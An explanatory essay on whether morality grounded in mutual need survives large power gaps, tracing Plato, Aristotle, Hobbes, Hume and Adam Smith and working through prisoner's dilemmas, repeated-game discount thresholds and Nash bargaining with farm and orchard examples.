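# Whether cooperation based on mutual need survives large differences in power

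## What is morality based on mutual need?

Morality based on mutual need is a family of views in moral and political philosophy which hold that people owe one another restraint and fair dealing because each of them gains from the restraint and work of the others. A farmer and a builder, for example, need each other's work, and both need neighbours who will not rob them. Such a view can give even someone with no particular love of other people a reason to behave well. But if obligations come from need, it is hard to see what obligations remain when one side grows so strong that it needs nothing from the other and has nothing to fear from it. Philosophers have pressed this worry on behalf of animals, the global poor and people with severe disabilities, and writers on AI have since raised it about machines more capable than the people they deal with.

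### Plato's city and Aristotle's shoemaker

In Plato's *Republic* (Books 2 to 4, in Paul Shorey's translation of 1930), Socrates looks for justice by imagining how a city begins. He proposes that it arises because none of us can supply all our own needs (369b). People give and take "because each supposes this to be better for himself". Four or five people are enough to start with: a farmer, a builder, a weaver, a cobbler and perhaps one more. Socrates asks whether the farmer might instead manage alone, spending a quarter of his time on his own food and the rest on his house, clothes and shoes. Adeimantus thinks sharing is easier, and Socrates agrees because people have different talents and a person does one job better than many. So the need that founds the city is milder than starvation, since the farmer could live by himself, though less well.

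When the city in Plato's Republic is complete, Socrates asks where justice is in it. Adeimantus guesses that it lies in some need the citizens have of one another (372a), and Socrates allows that this may be a good suggestion but doesn't settle on it. A few pages later, the citizens want luxuries and take land from their neighbours to supply them, so the city needs soldiers. To keep these armed guardians from savaging their fellow citizens, Socrates looks for people with the temperament of a well-bred dog, gentle to those it knows and fierce to strangers, and then for an education to go with it. Plato thus turns from need to character as soon as a stronger party enters the city, although Socrates could have answered that soldiers need shoes and bread.

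In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that reciprocity, the practice of returning good for good and harm for harm, holds a city together so long as the returns are proportionate. A shoemaker must give many shoes in return for a house, because a house is worth many shoes. The partners need not be equals. A doctor has little to trade with another doctor but a good deal to trade with a farmer, and money lets them compare what they bring. But exchange depends on mutual need, and Aristotle remarks that people do not exchange when neither needs the other, or when only one does (1133b). He also observes that people who cannot return harm for harm think of their position as slavery.

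Aristotle did not base human ties on need alone. In Book VIII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (on the Peped site, 2008), he reports the view that the rich and powerful need friends most of all, both to protect their prosperity, which is more at risk the greater it is, and to have someone to benefit with it. In *Book 9* he finds it strange to deny friends to the happy and self-sufficient man, since giving benefits is more the mark of a friend than receiving them. His remark about need concerns trade, and later writers made the further claim that all of justice works like trade.

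### Why a rule can pay everyone

The usual modern starting point is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working with the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). For example, suppose two farmers, A and B, have unguarded fields. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to leave the neighbour's harvest alone (cooperate) or raid it (defect). The payoffs below, with A's first, come from the version of the game in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, but any numbers ranked in the same order would work.

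| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by raiding. If B raids, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by raiding. A does better to raid whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. So both raid and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. Now suppose an enforceable rule against raiding binds them both. Their choice is then between both holding back and both raiding, and each farmer is 2 points better off if both hold back.

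The reasoning that leads each farmer to raid is *prudence*, which means reasoning from one's own interests or goals, whatever they are. Prudence need not be selfish. A farmer who raids to fund an orphanage is in the same trap as one who raids to buy wine. In his lecture *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), David Gauthier, the Canadian philosopher who did most to revive this kind of theory, broadens the word "egoist" to cover anyone who maximizes his own values, provided those values do not simply depend on other people's.

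Enough *care*, the weight that a party gives to another's welfare for its own sake, would remove the dilemma. If A counted each of B's points as worth more than two-thirds of one of its own, cooperating would be A's better choice whatever B did. Theorists of mutual need mostly don't assume this much care, because they want an argument that works on people who lack it.

Hence *mutual advantage theory*, the view that moral or just rules are those that each party gains by following, provided that others follow them. The last clause carries a difficulty, which Gauthier (1967), in *Morality and Advantage*, sets out with an example from the arms race. Two well-armed nations sign a disarmament pact. Both would rather disarm together than arm together, and each would like best of all to keep its weapons while the other scraps them. Where each can see what the other does, prudence is enough to hold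 the pact together, since cheating would bring cheating in return and put both back in the arms race. Where cheating is invisible, prudence tells each to cheat. Merely prudent nations therefore keep the pact in the open and break it in secret, and both lose by it. (Each would do well to make its own violations easier to detect, if it could.)

Gauthier concludes that everyone does better if all are moral than if all are prudent, but that any one person always does better by being prudent. This applies when a person's conduct has no effect on what others do; meeting the same partner repeatedly can change which choice is better. He does not think mutual advantage is all there is to morality, and he calls the simple version of the thesis an inadequate conception of it. But the example shows that, even between equals, a rule can benefit everyone while a particular act of obeying it does not benefit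 the person who obeys.

Unequal need creates a different problem, because it can remove the advantage of the rule itself. In a second example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Suppose each values the cap they have at 1 and the other's cap at 3. If they swap, each has 3, and if both keep their caps, each has 1. Someone who ends up with both caps has 4, and someone with none has 0. The payoffs are in the same order as the farmers', so ordinary trade has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, and both benefit from a rule that each must hand over what they promised.

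If Rose loses interest in blue caps, Bill's cap is worth nothing to her, and swapping would take her from 1 to 0. Bill still wants the trade as much as before, but a rule is mutually advantageous only if *both* sides prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, and Rose no longer does. This is a numerical example of Aristotle's one-sided case.

### Two kinds of contract

Philosophers who derive morality from agreement divide into two camps. *Contractarianism*, which includes mutual advantage theory, descends from Thomas Hobbes, and Gauthier is its best-known modern defender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, it assumes that people are primarily self-interested and looks for the moral rules they would agree to because the rules benefit them. *Contractualism* comes from Rousseau and Kant, and its leading current version is T. M. Scanlon's. For Scanlon,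 an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Both camps expect people to justify themselves to one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that their motives differ. Contractarians offer justifications to get others to do what serves their own interests, while contractualists want to be able to justify themselves for its own sake, because others are their moral equals. Bargaining power therefore strongly affects which rules contractarians arrive at, whereas contractualists try to exclude its influence entirely.

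### Surplus, baseline and threat

Bargaining power matters so much to contractarians that they have borrowed a vocabulary for it, and the quickest way to learn the terms is through an example. Ana grows apples and makes $100 a week selling them at her gate. Her neighbour Ben makes $60 a week hauling goods in his van. If Ben drove Ana's apples to the town market, they would make $260 a week together.

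Ana's $100 and Ben's $60 are their *no-interaction baselines*, what each would have if the other did not exist. The extra $100 they can make only together is the *cooperative surplus*. To get it they must agree on a split, which will depend on the *disagreement point*, what each is left with if the talks fail. If Ben would then simply go back to his hauling, the disagreement point equals the baseline, and splitting the surplus evenly gives Ana $150 and Ben $110.

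But Ana's customers come up a lane that Ben could block with his van. Blocking it would cut her takings to $40 and cost him $10 in lost work. If Ana believes he would do it, they bargain from $40 for her and $50 for him, and splitting the rest evenly gives Ana $125 and Ben $135. The threat gains Ben $25 a week even though he never carries it out. The philosopher John Rawls had such results in mind when he objected to the principle "to each according to his threat advantage". Some contractarians, including Gauthier, accept the point and insist on a starting position that nobody reached by coercion. Philosophers disagree about whether they can do so without bringing in a moral rule that no bargain produced.

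*Leverage* is the power to withhold something the other party needs or to harm them. Ben can do both, by keeping his van at home or by parking it across the lane. So far, Ana can only withhold her apples.

### Capability, power and need

One party can be much more capable than another and still need the other a great deal. Capability is what a party can do, power is how far it can get its way when others resist, and need is what it cannot get without the others, or can get only on worse terms. A surgeon may be better than any nurse in her hospital at every task a nurse performs, but she still cannot operate without one. A general has the power to have his cook shot, but he depends on the cook for his meals. Aristotle's unequal partners, the doctor and the farmer, trade *because* they differ. The important factor is therefore the stronger party's *independence*, the degree to which it can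 reach its goals without the weaker party's contribution.

In the orchard example, suppose Ana buys a van and, after paying for it, makes $230 a week by herself. She and Ben now earn $290 working apart, compared with the $260 they could make as partners, so there is no surplus left to divide. She no longer needs him, but she still fears him, because her van uses the same lane and he can shut her in. She therefore still has good reason to stay on good terms with him. Then the council opens a second road to the orchard, and she no longer has to fear him either. If the road had come before the van, Ana would for a while have needed Ben without fearing him.

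These two changes match the libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson's two motives for accepting morality, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: we are vulnerable to one another's attacks, and we can all gain from cooperation. A party falls outside a contractarian agreement only when the others have lost both motives for including it, because a party that contributes nothing may still be able to disrupt what the others produce.

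When Ana stops needing Ben, he drops back to the $60 he would have had without her. Once she stops fearing him, he can drop below that. Suppose Ana finds that she could save $5 a week on storage by stacking her crates in the old lane. That would shut Ben in, and he would lose most of his work. Earlier she would never have tried it, because he could have blocked her in return. People who worry about the weaker party in an unequal relationship sometimes mean the loss of trade and sometimes mean the worse problem of harm that the weaker party can no longer deter.

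### What "survive" might mean

Asking whether the cooperation between Ana and Ben survives could mean asking any of three questions. The first is whether Ana will in fact keep the lane clear, which people settle by watching what stronger parties do. The second is whether she has reason to keep it clear. Gauthier thought a moral theory had to answer this question. In a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, he doubts the use of any theory that cannot show its duties to be "truly endorsed in each individual's reason". The third is whether she would wrong Ben by stacking the crates. Stacking them might wrong him whether or not she has a prudent reason to refrain, and whether or not she ever does it.

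The answers can differ. Ana may leave the lane open for years out of habit, even if she has no prudential reason to. If she is fond of Ben, keeping it open is prudent because it serves one of her own goals, not because of the old bargain. If she is not fond of him and gains nothing from the rule, a strict mutual advantage theorist will say that no rule of justice holds between them, so blocking the lane with crates does Ben no injustice. A contractualist will say that blocking it plainly wrongs him, since he could reasonably reject a principle that lets people shut in their neighbours to save $5 a week, but this verdict does not predict what Ana will do. Some writers divide even the moral question, as David Hume did in the eighteenth century when he held that people would owe powerless creatures gentle treatment but not justice.

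## What did Hobbes and Hume say is owed to the powerless?

### Glaucon's compact

Early in Book 2 of Plato's *Republic*, before Socrates founds his city of farmers and cobblers, Glaucon gives a harsher account of where justice comes from. He doesn't believe it, but he makes it as strong as he can because he wants to hear Socrates refute it. On this account, doing wrong benefits the person who does it, but suffering wrong harms people more than doing it benefits them. After experiencing both, people who lack the power to do wrong without suffering it agree with one another to give up both, and they call the terms of their agreement law and justice (358e–359b). Justice is thus a compromise between the best life, wronging others with impunity, and the worst, being wronged with no means of revenge.

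Suppose that a robber gains 2 from robbing a neighbour and the victim loses 5. Two people who can rob each other will both end up at −3, so each gains 3 from a pact against robbery that leaves them both at 0. But someone too strong to be robbed gets 2 outside the pact and 0 inside it. Glaucon says that a real man with this kind of power would be mad to join.

Glaucon adds that even the people who keep the compact do so unwillingly. In his story, a shepherd in Lydia found a gold ring that made him invisible whenever he turned it inwards. He used it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon argues that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would soon behave alike. The ring protected the shepherd from retaliation without making him physically stronger, so the strength that matters to Glaucon is the ability to do harm without suffering any in return.

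Glaucon's compact covers only harm, not trade. So a strong man who needs shoes might still seem to have a reason to make an agreement with the cobbler.

### Hobbes on equality and irresistible power

In *De Cive* (1642), Thomas Hobbes grants that people can do a great deal for one another through mutual help. But he thinks they could get the same benefits more effectively through dominion, or rule over others, and that if nobody feared anybody, people would pursue dominion more greedily than society. He concludes that all large and lasting societies began in mutual fear. On this view, a strong man's need for shoes gives him a reason to deal fairly with a cobbler only if he can't force the cobbler to make them.

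Hobbes traces the fear partly to people's will to hurt one another and partly to their equality. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*, he allows that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but he says that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He finds people even more equal in mind. Prudence comes from experience, which equal time gives equally to everyone, and he jokes that there is no better sign of an equal distribution than that every man is content with his share. (He sets aside science, which he says very few people have.)

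According to *De Cive*, people who can do equal things to each other are equals, and killing is the greatest thing anyone can do. A weak person who can poison a strong one is therefore his equal. Much of Hobbes's case for restraint rests on the factual claim that the weak can kill the strong, which could be false. A plot works only against someone who is mortal and sometimes off guard, and a confederacy works only if the weak can find one another and agree on a plan. Even Hobbes's reply to the Foole, a character who asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it benefits him, assumes that the covenant-breaker will need allies.

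In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers what would follow if one man had irresistible power. He is arguing that God's right to rule comes from his power, not from any gratitude people owe him for creating them. By nature, Hobbes says, everyone had a right to everything, including a right to reign over everyone else. Nobody could enforce that right, so for safety's sake people gave it up and set up a sovereign by common consent. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled and defended both himself and the others "according to his own discretion". Hobbes concludes that dominion belongs naturally to anyone whose power is irresistible.

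Hobbes accepts the harsh consequences of this in the case of God. Job's friends assume he suffers because he sinned. But God, as Hobbes reads the story, declares Job innocent and justifies the suffering by pointing to his own power. Hobbes adds that God could justly have afflicted Adam even if Adam had never sinned, as he afflicts animals, which cannot sin.

The equality Hobbes describes in chapter 13 is thus a factual premise, and chapter 31 shows what his argument implies if that premise is false. Roughly equal people all have reason to give up the natural right to rule, but a party that no one can resist has no such reason, so it keeps the right.

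*De Cive* applies the same reasoning to people. A conqueror may compel the conquered to give some guarantee of future obedience, as a healthy man may compel a sick one or an adult a child. Hobbes thinks it absurd to release a weak person who is in your power, because that makes him both strong and an enemy. For Hobbes, the prospect that the weak will catch up with the strong is a reason to subdue them now, rather than a reason to be kind to them, as people sometimes hope. This argument does not apply to people who will always be weak, but they gain nothing from the exception, because Hobbes goes on to say that irresistible power confers a right of dominion over all who cannot resist.

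Hobbes uses "right" to mean only a liberty to use one's powers as reason directs, so he isn't praising the irresistible ruler by granting him one. He means that where no common power stands over both sides, nothing one does to the other is unjust. Even then, a man who claims that an act is necessary for his preservation without believing it can break the laws of nature, although he does his victim no injustice. Needless cruelty could therefore still be a fault. David Hume, writing a century later, gives such restraints outside justice a far larger role.

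### Hume's powerless creatures

In section III of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that justice, by which he mainly means respect for property and promises, exists only because it is useful. He tests this by imagining different conditions of life and asking whether justice would still be useful in them. It would have no use if goods were unlimited, which is why nobody owns the air. If everyone cared as much about others as about themselves, no one would bother to mark where a neighbour's field ends. The rules also lapse in extreme want, so a shipwrecked man who grabs whatever will save him commits no crime. Ordinary life lies between these extremes, where the rules are useful enough to bind us.

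Later writers call these in-between conditions the *circumstances of justice*, and John Rawls adopted them in his own theory. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, lists moderate scarcity, moderate selfishness and rough equality of power. She finds the third implicit in Hume's earlier *Treatise* and clearer in the *Enquiry*. The evidence for it comes mostly from one paragraph of the *Enquiry* (3.18), in which Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak in body and mind ever to resist us, or to make us feel their resentment however badly we provoked them.

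Hume says we would not, "properly speaking", be under any restraint of justice towards these creatures. They could have no rights or property against us, so they would hold their possessions only by our permission and would have to hand over whatever we wanted. Our dealings with them would not amount to a society, because a society "supposes a degree of equality". But the laws of humanity would still bind us to treat them gently, and he says our compassion and kindness would be the only check on our will. Humanity, in his sense, is a disinterested preference for other people's happiness over their misery.

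Hume's reason, given at the end of the paragraph, is that restraints on a power so firmly established would be "totally useless", since no inconvenience ever results from using it. But the restraints would be extremely useful to the creatures. The argument works only if the creatures' interests don't count as part of the public good that justice serves, and whether they should count is a large part of what was in question. A defender of Hume can reply that he is explaining how a practice gets started among people who each have a reason to start it. This is a fair reading, and it makes the paragraph more plausible as an account of how rules of property arise, but weaker as an account of what the strong owe.

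Hume describes the creatures' side of the relationship as "servile obedience", so they might do useful work for us, such as cooking all our meals and digging all our ditches. Even if we depended heavily on that work, on his view we would owe them no justice, because they could never withhold it. As in *De Cive*, the stronger party's need protects the weaker party only if the weaker party can refuse to meet it.

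Hume separately considers a case in which nobody needs anybody else (3.20). He says that if each person could survive and have children alone, so solitary a being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. Once there are families, their members need rules among themselves. When families join into one society, the rules spread to all of it, and when several societies deal with each other for mutual advantage, the boundaries of justice widen again. This is a hopeful picture of moral progress, but it ties the reach of justice to the usefulness of these dealings, and Hume gives no assurance that justice will still extend as far if they stop.

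### Animals, Native Americans and women

Hume applies the thought experiment to real cases (3.19). He says humans are plainly in this position with regard to animals, and leaves it to others to decide how far animals can reason. He writes that the superiority of Europeans over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine" that the same relation held, and led Europeans to throw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The word "imagine" suggests that he thought the Europeans were mistaken, and that Native Americans were never so powerless as to fall outside justice. But even if the Europeans had been right about their own power, they would still have owed the people they conquered gentle treatment, and by Hume's own account they did not give it. So the safeguard he relies on failed in the one case he offers of people who believed themselves all-powerful over other humans.

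Hume says that in many nations men reduce women to a similar slavery and deny them all property. He thinks that men, when united, have enough bodily force everywhere to maintain this "severe tyranny", but that women commonly break up the men's confederacy by their "insinuation, address, and charms" and gain a share in the rights of society. The explanation is patronising, but it describes a real mechanism. The stronger side is a coalition, and it can't stay united because its members want things from individual women that they can't easily get by force. This differs from Hobbes's account, in which the weak are dangerous because they can combine.

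### Does justice require rough equality of power?

Commentators disagree about who belongs in Hume's excluded class, and Zagorac collects several of their views. Martha Nussbaum argues that his criteria exclude people with physical and mental disabilities, along with women and animals. Simon Hope replies that rough equality of power reflects how much human agents depend on one another, and that Hume's word "species" shows he never meant to allow so great an imbalance between humans. Jacqueline Taylor holds that human beings can make their resentment felt "except in extreme cases". Arthur Kuflik points out that animals do resist, so they must lack *effective* resistance.

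Hope's reading brings all humans inside justice, but only because no human happens to be that much stronger than another. Like the equality Hobbes describes, this is a fact about our species that could change. Brian Barry imagines our species meeting one with advanced technology, making us the weak creatures. He says that on Hume's view, justice would be suspended at once, even among humans. That last part seems too quick, because humans would still be roughly equal to one another and could still gain from rules about whatever the newcomers let them keep. But on Hume's view, the newcomers would owe them only gentle treatment.

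If justice rests entirely on usefulness, as Hume held, then equality of power matters only because it makes restraint useful, and restraint might be useful without it. Andreou (2017), in *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice*, challenges the Humean claim that justice has a place only where people's ends conflict, goods are moderately scarce and nobody is much more powerful than anybody else. She argues that rules restraining people's claims to things can benefit everyone even when their ends don't conflict or their power is far from equal. So if justice has a place wherever such rules would be mutually advantageous, it doesn't require rough equality of power.

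An example illustrates the part of her claim about power. Suppose that a lord can take anything he likes from a farming family, who could never fight him off. They know he will take whatever they don't need to stay alive, so they grow only 12 sacks of grain, of which they keep 10 and he takes 2. Now suppose he binds himself to take only a quarter of the crop. The family works harder and grows 24 sacks, of which they keep 18 and he gets 6. Both sides gain from the restraint, although their power is as unequal as before. Hume was therefore too quick to say that no inconvenience results from an unchecked power, since the lord got 4 fewer sacks a year when his power was unchecked.

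But the lord gains only because he can't command the family's best effort and has to induce it. If he buys a machine that can get 30 sacks from the same land without the family, keeping his promise means receiving 6 sacks instead of 30. The rule still helps the family, but he now loses 24 sacks a year by following it, so it is no longer mutually advantageous. This is consistent with Andreou's conclusion, which is conditional on mutual advantage. She shows that a gap in power needn't end justice between two parties, even on a mutual advantage view. But her argument doesn't cover a party that gains nothing from restraint, and the people at its mercy have to rely on its humanity, as Hume's creatures did.

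### How much protection is humanity?

Hume valued the virtue of humanity highly in its own right. In the section of the *Enquiry* on benevolence, he retells the story of the Athenian statesman Pericles, whose friends stood around his deathbed listing his victories. Pericles told them they had left out the best thing about him, that no citizen had ever worn mourning because of him. In Jonathan Bennett's modernised version, *An Enquiry into the Sources of Morals*, Hume adds that the one real privilege of high position is the ability to shelter those beneath. Humanity also reaches further than bargaining. Zagorac observes that it requires no return from the people it benefits, who may be distant strangers, long dead, or characters in a play.

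She doubts, all the same, that it is enough to protect the vulnerable, and gives four reasons.

- Humanity "feels extensive, but acts narrow". We may feel for everyone, but we mostly help people close to us, and Hume doesn't consider it a vice to stop there.
- Even within that circle, much of it is optional. Hume recognises some firm duties, such as a father's to his children, but otherwise helping makes a person admirable and holding back is no great fault.
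- Gentle treatment leaves the inequality as it was, and on her reading it gives way whenever the interests of the weak conflict with our own.
- The strong decide what is good for the weak. She takes an example from Michael Ridge, in which travellers with advanced technology find a people whose planet faces an ecological disaster. The travellers offer to move them to another planet where they would live just as well. They refuse, and the travellers move them anyway, out of humanity.

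Her claim that humanity always gives way to our own interests seems too strong. Suppose Ana, from the orchard, could save $5 a week by stacking crates in a lane that Ben needs for his living, and Ben has no law or neighbours to turn to. A humane person in her place would surely notice that Ben stands to lose far more than she would gain, and might well leave the lane clear. But Hume says that the powerless must instantly give up whatever we covet. So if Ana wants the lane badly enough to take it, Ben can appeal to her kindness but cannot complain that she has taken something of his. The people in Ridge's example likewise lack the standing to say no, and more kindness from the travellers wouldn't help.

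### Adam Smith on conquest

Hume's friend Adam Smith looked harder at what Europeans had done overseas. According to Bréban and Dellemotte, in *Remote Encounters of a Distant Kind*, Smith thought that greed drove European colonialism and that it brought "dreadful misfortunes" on the conquered peoples. He did not think every colonisation had to end this way, and he partly blamed the accident that Europeans had firearms. He also thought "civilized" nations had more humanity and compassion than the peoples they conquered, whom he admired for their self-command. If humanity reliably restrained the strong, these conquerors should have been unusually gentle. On Bréban and Dellemotte's reading, Smith's explanation is that love of domination overrode their sympathy.

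Smith didn't expect the strong to be reliably prudent either. In Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he calculates that Britain only lost by ruling its colonies as it then managed them. The last war alone, which he calls altogether a colony quarrel, had cost more than ninety million pounds. He argues that most of Britain's people would be better off if it let the colonies go and signed a trade treaty with them. Yet he says that no nation has ever voluntarily given up a province, however troublesome it was to govern. Doing so, he says, wounds the nation's pride and deprives the governing class of many posts of "trust and profit". A stronger nation can therefore fail to show restraint even when restraint would benefit the nation as a whole, because the people who decide would lose by it.

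In a passage quoted in the Libertarian Institute's *Adam Smith and Equality of Force*, Smith argues that only an equality of courage and force, "by inspiring mutual fear", can bring independent nations to some sort of respect for one another's rights. He speculates that the conquered peoples may one day grow stronger, or the Europeans weaker, until all parts of the world reach that equality.

Smith's prediction about how nations behave is close to Hobbes's, but Smith calls the conquests unjust and speaks of rights that the stronger nations were failing to respect. On Hume's account, a people who really could not resist would have had no such rights, whereas Smith thinks they had the rights and lacked only the means to enforce them. He says commerce is the most likely way for them to get those means, because it carries knowledge and improvements from one country to another. If he is right,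 trade can protect a weaker nation by making it stronger, and that protection could last after its partners stop needing what it sells.

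## When does it pay the stronger party to keep cooperating?

Hobbes and Hume both considered parties so strong that nobody could resist them. Most stronger parties are less powerful than that, and they need the weaker party a little, will need it for a few more years, or may need it again one day. Game theory can be used to work out how much need is enough to keep them cooperating.

### Repeated dealings

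Each farmer in the prisoner's dilemma does better by raiding if the two meet only once. If they farm side by side for years, a raid this season can lead to raids in every later season, and that prospect may deter them both.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of experiments, uses the standard letters for the payoffs. In the farmers' game, a farmer gets T, the temptation (5), for raiding a neighbour who holds back; R, the reward (3), when both hold back; P, the punishment (1), when both raid; and S, the sucker's payoff (0), for holding back while the other raids.

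Suppose each farmer holds back until the other raids, then raids every season from then on. Game theorists call this strategy the *grim trigger*. Whether the threat deters farmer A depends on his *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much he values the next season relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a point next season is worth 0.9 to him now, and a point the season after is worth 0.81. A low δ can mean that he is impatient, or that the two farmers may soon stop being neighbours.

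If A keeps the peace, he gets R every season, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If he raids, he gets T once and P in every season after that, which is worth

T + δP/(1 − δ)

Keeping the peace is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

S does not affect the result because A never expects to hold back while B raids. With the farmers' payoffs, A needs a discount factor of at least 2/4, or 0.5, to keep cooperating.

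Now suppose A builds a strong barn, so that endless raiding would leave him with more than 1 a season. T and R stay the same.

| A's payoff once both raid (P) | What he loses each season by ending the peace (R − P) | Discount factor he needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0 | no discount factor is high enough |

A raid always gains A 2 points, once. Without the barn, he then loses 2 points in every later season, so even moderate concern for the future is enough to deter him. When P is 2.8, he loses only 0.2 points a season, and it would take ten seasons to cancel his gain. When P is 3, he loses nothing afterward, so he does better to raid even if he is perfectly far-sighted. Taking a long view gives a powerful party a reason to behave well only if it has something to lose in the future.

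As the stronger party grows more independent, its P rises. Between trading partners, P is what the stronger party can earn after the other stops cooperating, and Ana's van raised hers from $100 a week to $230. The weaker party's P need not change. Farmer B still needs a discount factor of only 0.5, and he may be far more patient than that, but A must be patient enough too. Maor (2010) explains in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* that when players have different discount factors, the grim trigger is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by abandoning alone) only if each player's discount factor is above some threshold.

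The threat also works only if B survives the raid and can raid back. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to an open gunfight. Repetition won't protect them, however long they expect to live in the same town, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

A gap in wealth can weaken the threat in a similar way. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues study a game in which players receive an income each round and choose how much to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. Suppose there are two players and the pot grows by a factor of 1.6. Each unit a player contributes returns 0.8 to each of them, so she loses 0.2. By their formula, players with equal incomes can sustain full contributions if the chance of another round is at least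 0.25. But a player with an income of 4, whose partner has an income of 1, will hold back even if another round is nearly certain. Holding back all 4 units saves her 0.8 in every round, including the first, while her partner can deprive her of at most 0.8 in each later round, so she always comes out ahead.

Inequality makes cooperation impossible only past a certain point, and smaller inequalities can help if the richer player is also the more productive one. Suppose the pot multiplies one player's contributions by 1.9 and the other's by 1.3. With equal incomes, the less productive player is more tempted to hold back, and full contributions require at least a 0.37 chance of another round. If the more productive player has about 2.2 times the other's income, the required chance falls to 0.17, because the less productive player now has less to hold back and more to lose.

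Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Two farmers who each expect the other to raid will go on raiding however patient they are. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas, most of them repeated games where chance decided after each round whether to continue. They used the data to estimate what share of people would cooperate in the opening round of a game with moderate temptations. Raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 raised the predicted share from 49 to 62 percent among people playing their first game, and from 20 to 81 percent among people playing their fifteenth. People apparently learn from experience whether cooperation is worth it. Dal Bó and Fréchette also report, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, that cooperation declined with experience to low levels where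 it could not be an equilibrium.

In the pooled data, players also cooperated less when the gain from cheating, T − R, was large compared with R − P. For farmer A, the barn raises that ratio from 1 to 10, well above the ratios in these experiments. The players were equals, so the data support the general logic of the condition but don't show how people treat a weaker partner.

### Paying to keep the peace

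When A's P reaches 3, the old peace fails because A gets 3 points a season with or without it. But B would still lose 2 points a season if it ended, so he could offer A one point a season to keep holding back. A would then get 4 from peace and would need a discount factor of at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 3), or 0.5. B would get 2 and would need at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75. If both are that patient, the peace survives even though A no longer needs it.

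To estimate how much the weaker party will have to give up, economists usually use the bargaining solution John Nash proposed in 1950. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, describes it as the agreement that maximizes the product of each party's gain over its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. When every unit of what they are dividing has the same value to both parties, each gets its disagreement point plus half of the remainder.

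Suppose a miller and a grower can produce 100 sacks of flour a year together, but only 20 each apart. The miller then buys land and can make 60 alone. Later he hires guards so he can seize the grower's field if talks fail. Seizing it would leave him with 70 sacks, which is his own 60 plus her 20, minus 10 for the guards.

| | Miller if talks fail | Grower if talks fail | Left to split | Agreement |
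|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal partners | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 / 50 |
| Miller has his own land | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 / 30 |
| Miller can also take her field | 70 | 0 | 30 | 85 / 15 |

Because of the land, the grower gets 20 fewer sacks a year, but with 30 she is still better off than if the miller didn't exist. The guards reduce this to 15, less than the 20 she could have made alone. She accepts because refusing would leave her with nothing.

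As Mohseni points out, bargaining theory doesn't require the disagreement point to match what a party had before the two met, so a peaceful and efficient agreement can leave the weaker party worse off than if they had never met. The equal split may also overstate the weaker party's share. A miller who is better at holding out might take nine-tenths of what is left to split, which would make the agreement 97 to 3.

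Cooperation in the economist's sense is quite secure in the last row of the table, since both sides prefer it to a breakdown. So a stronger party's continued trading is weak evidence that the trade is good for the weaker party. Still, the grower benefits from the miller's remaining need for her work. If a machine let him make all 100 sacks from both fields without her, she could offer him only a saving of the 10 sacks he would otherwise spend on guards to seize her field. If they split that saving equally, she would get 5 sacks.

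### When both sides know the date

So far the stronger party's need has stayed the same from year to year. Suppose instead that A is still building his barn. Both farmers know it will be ready after the tenth harvest, and that from then on A will lose nothing by raiding.

In the tenth season, both farmers raid, because the raids afterwards will come whatever either of them does. In the ninth, each knows that the other will raid next year regardless, so holding back gains him nothing and both raid again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier season, back to the first. By this argument, which game theorists call backward induction, B won't hold back in any of the ten years in which A will need him to.

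The argument requires each farmer to reason this way, to expect the other to do so, and to expect the other to expect it. Real people reason less thoroughly. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that in games with a fixed number of rounds, players often cooperate far more in the first round than in the last. A known end still reduces cooperation somewhat. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of fixed length and found that the prospect of future play significantly reduced opportunism, in a pattern close to what the theory predicts.

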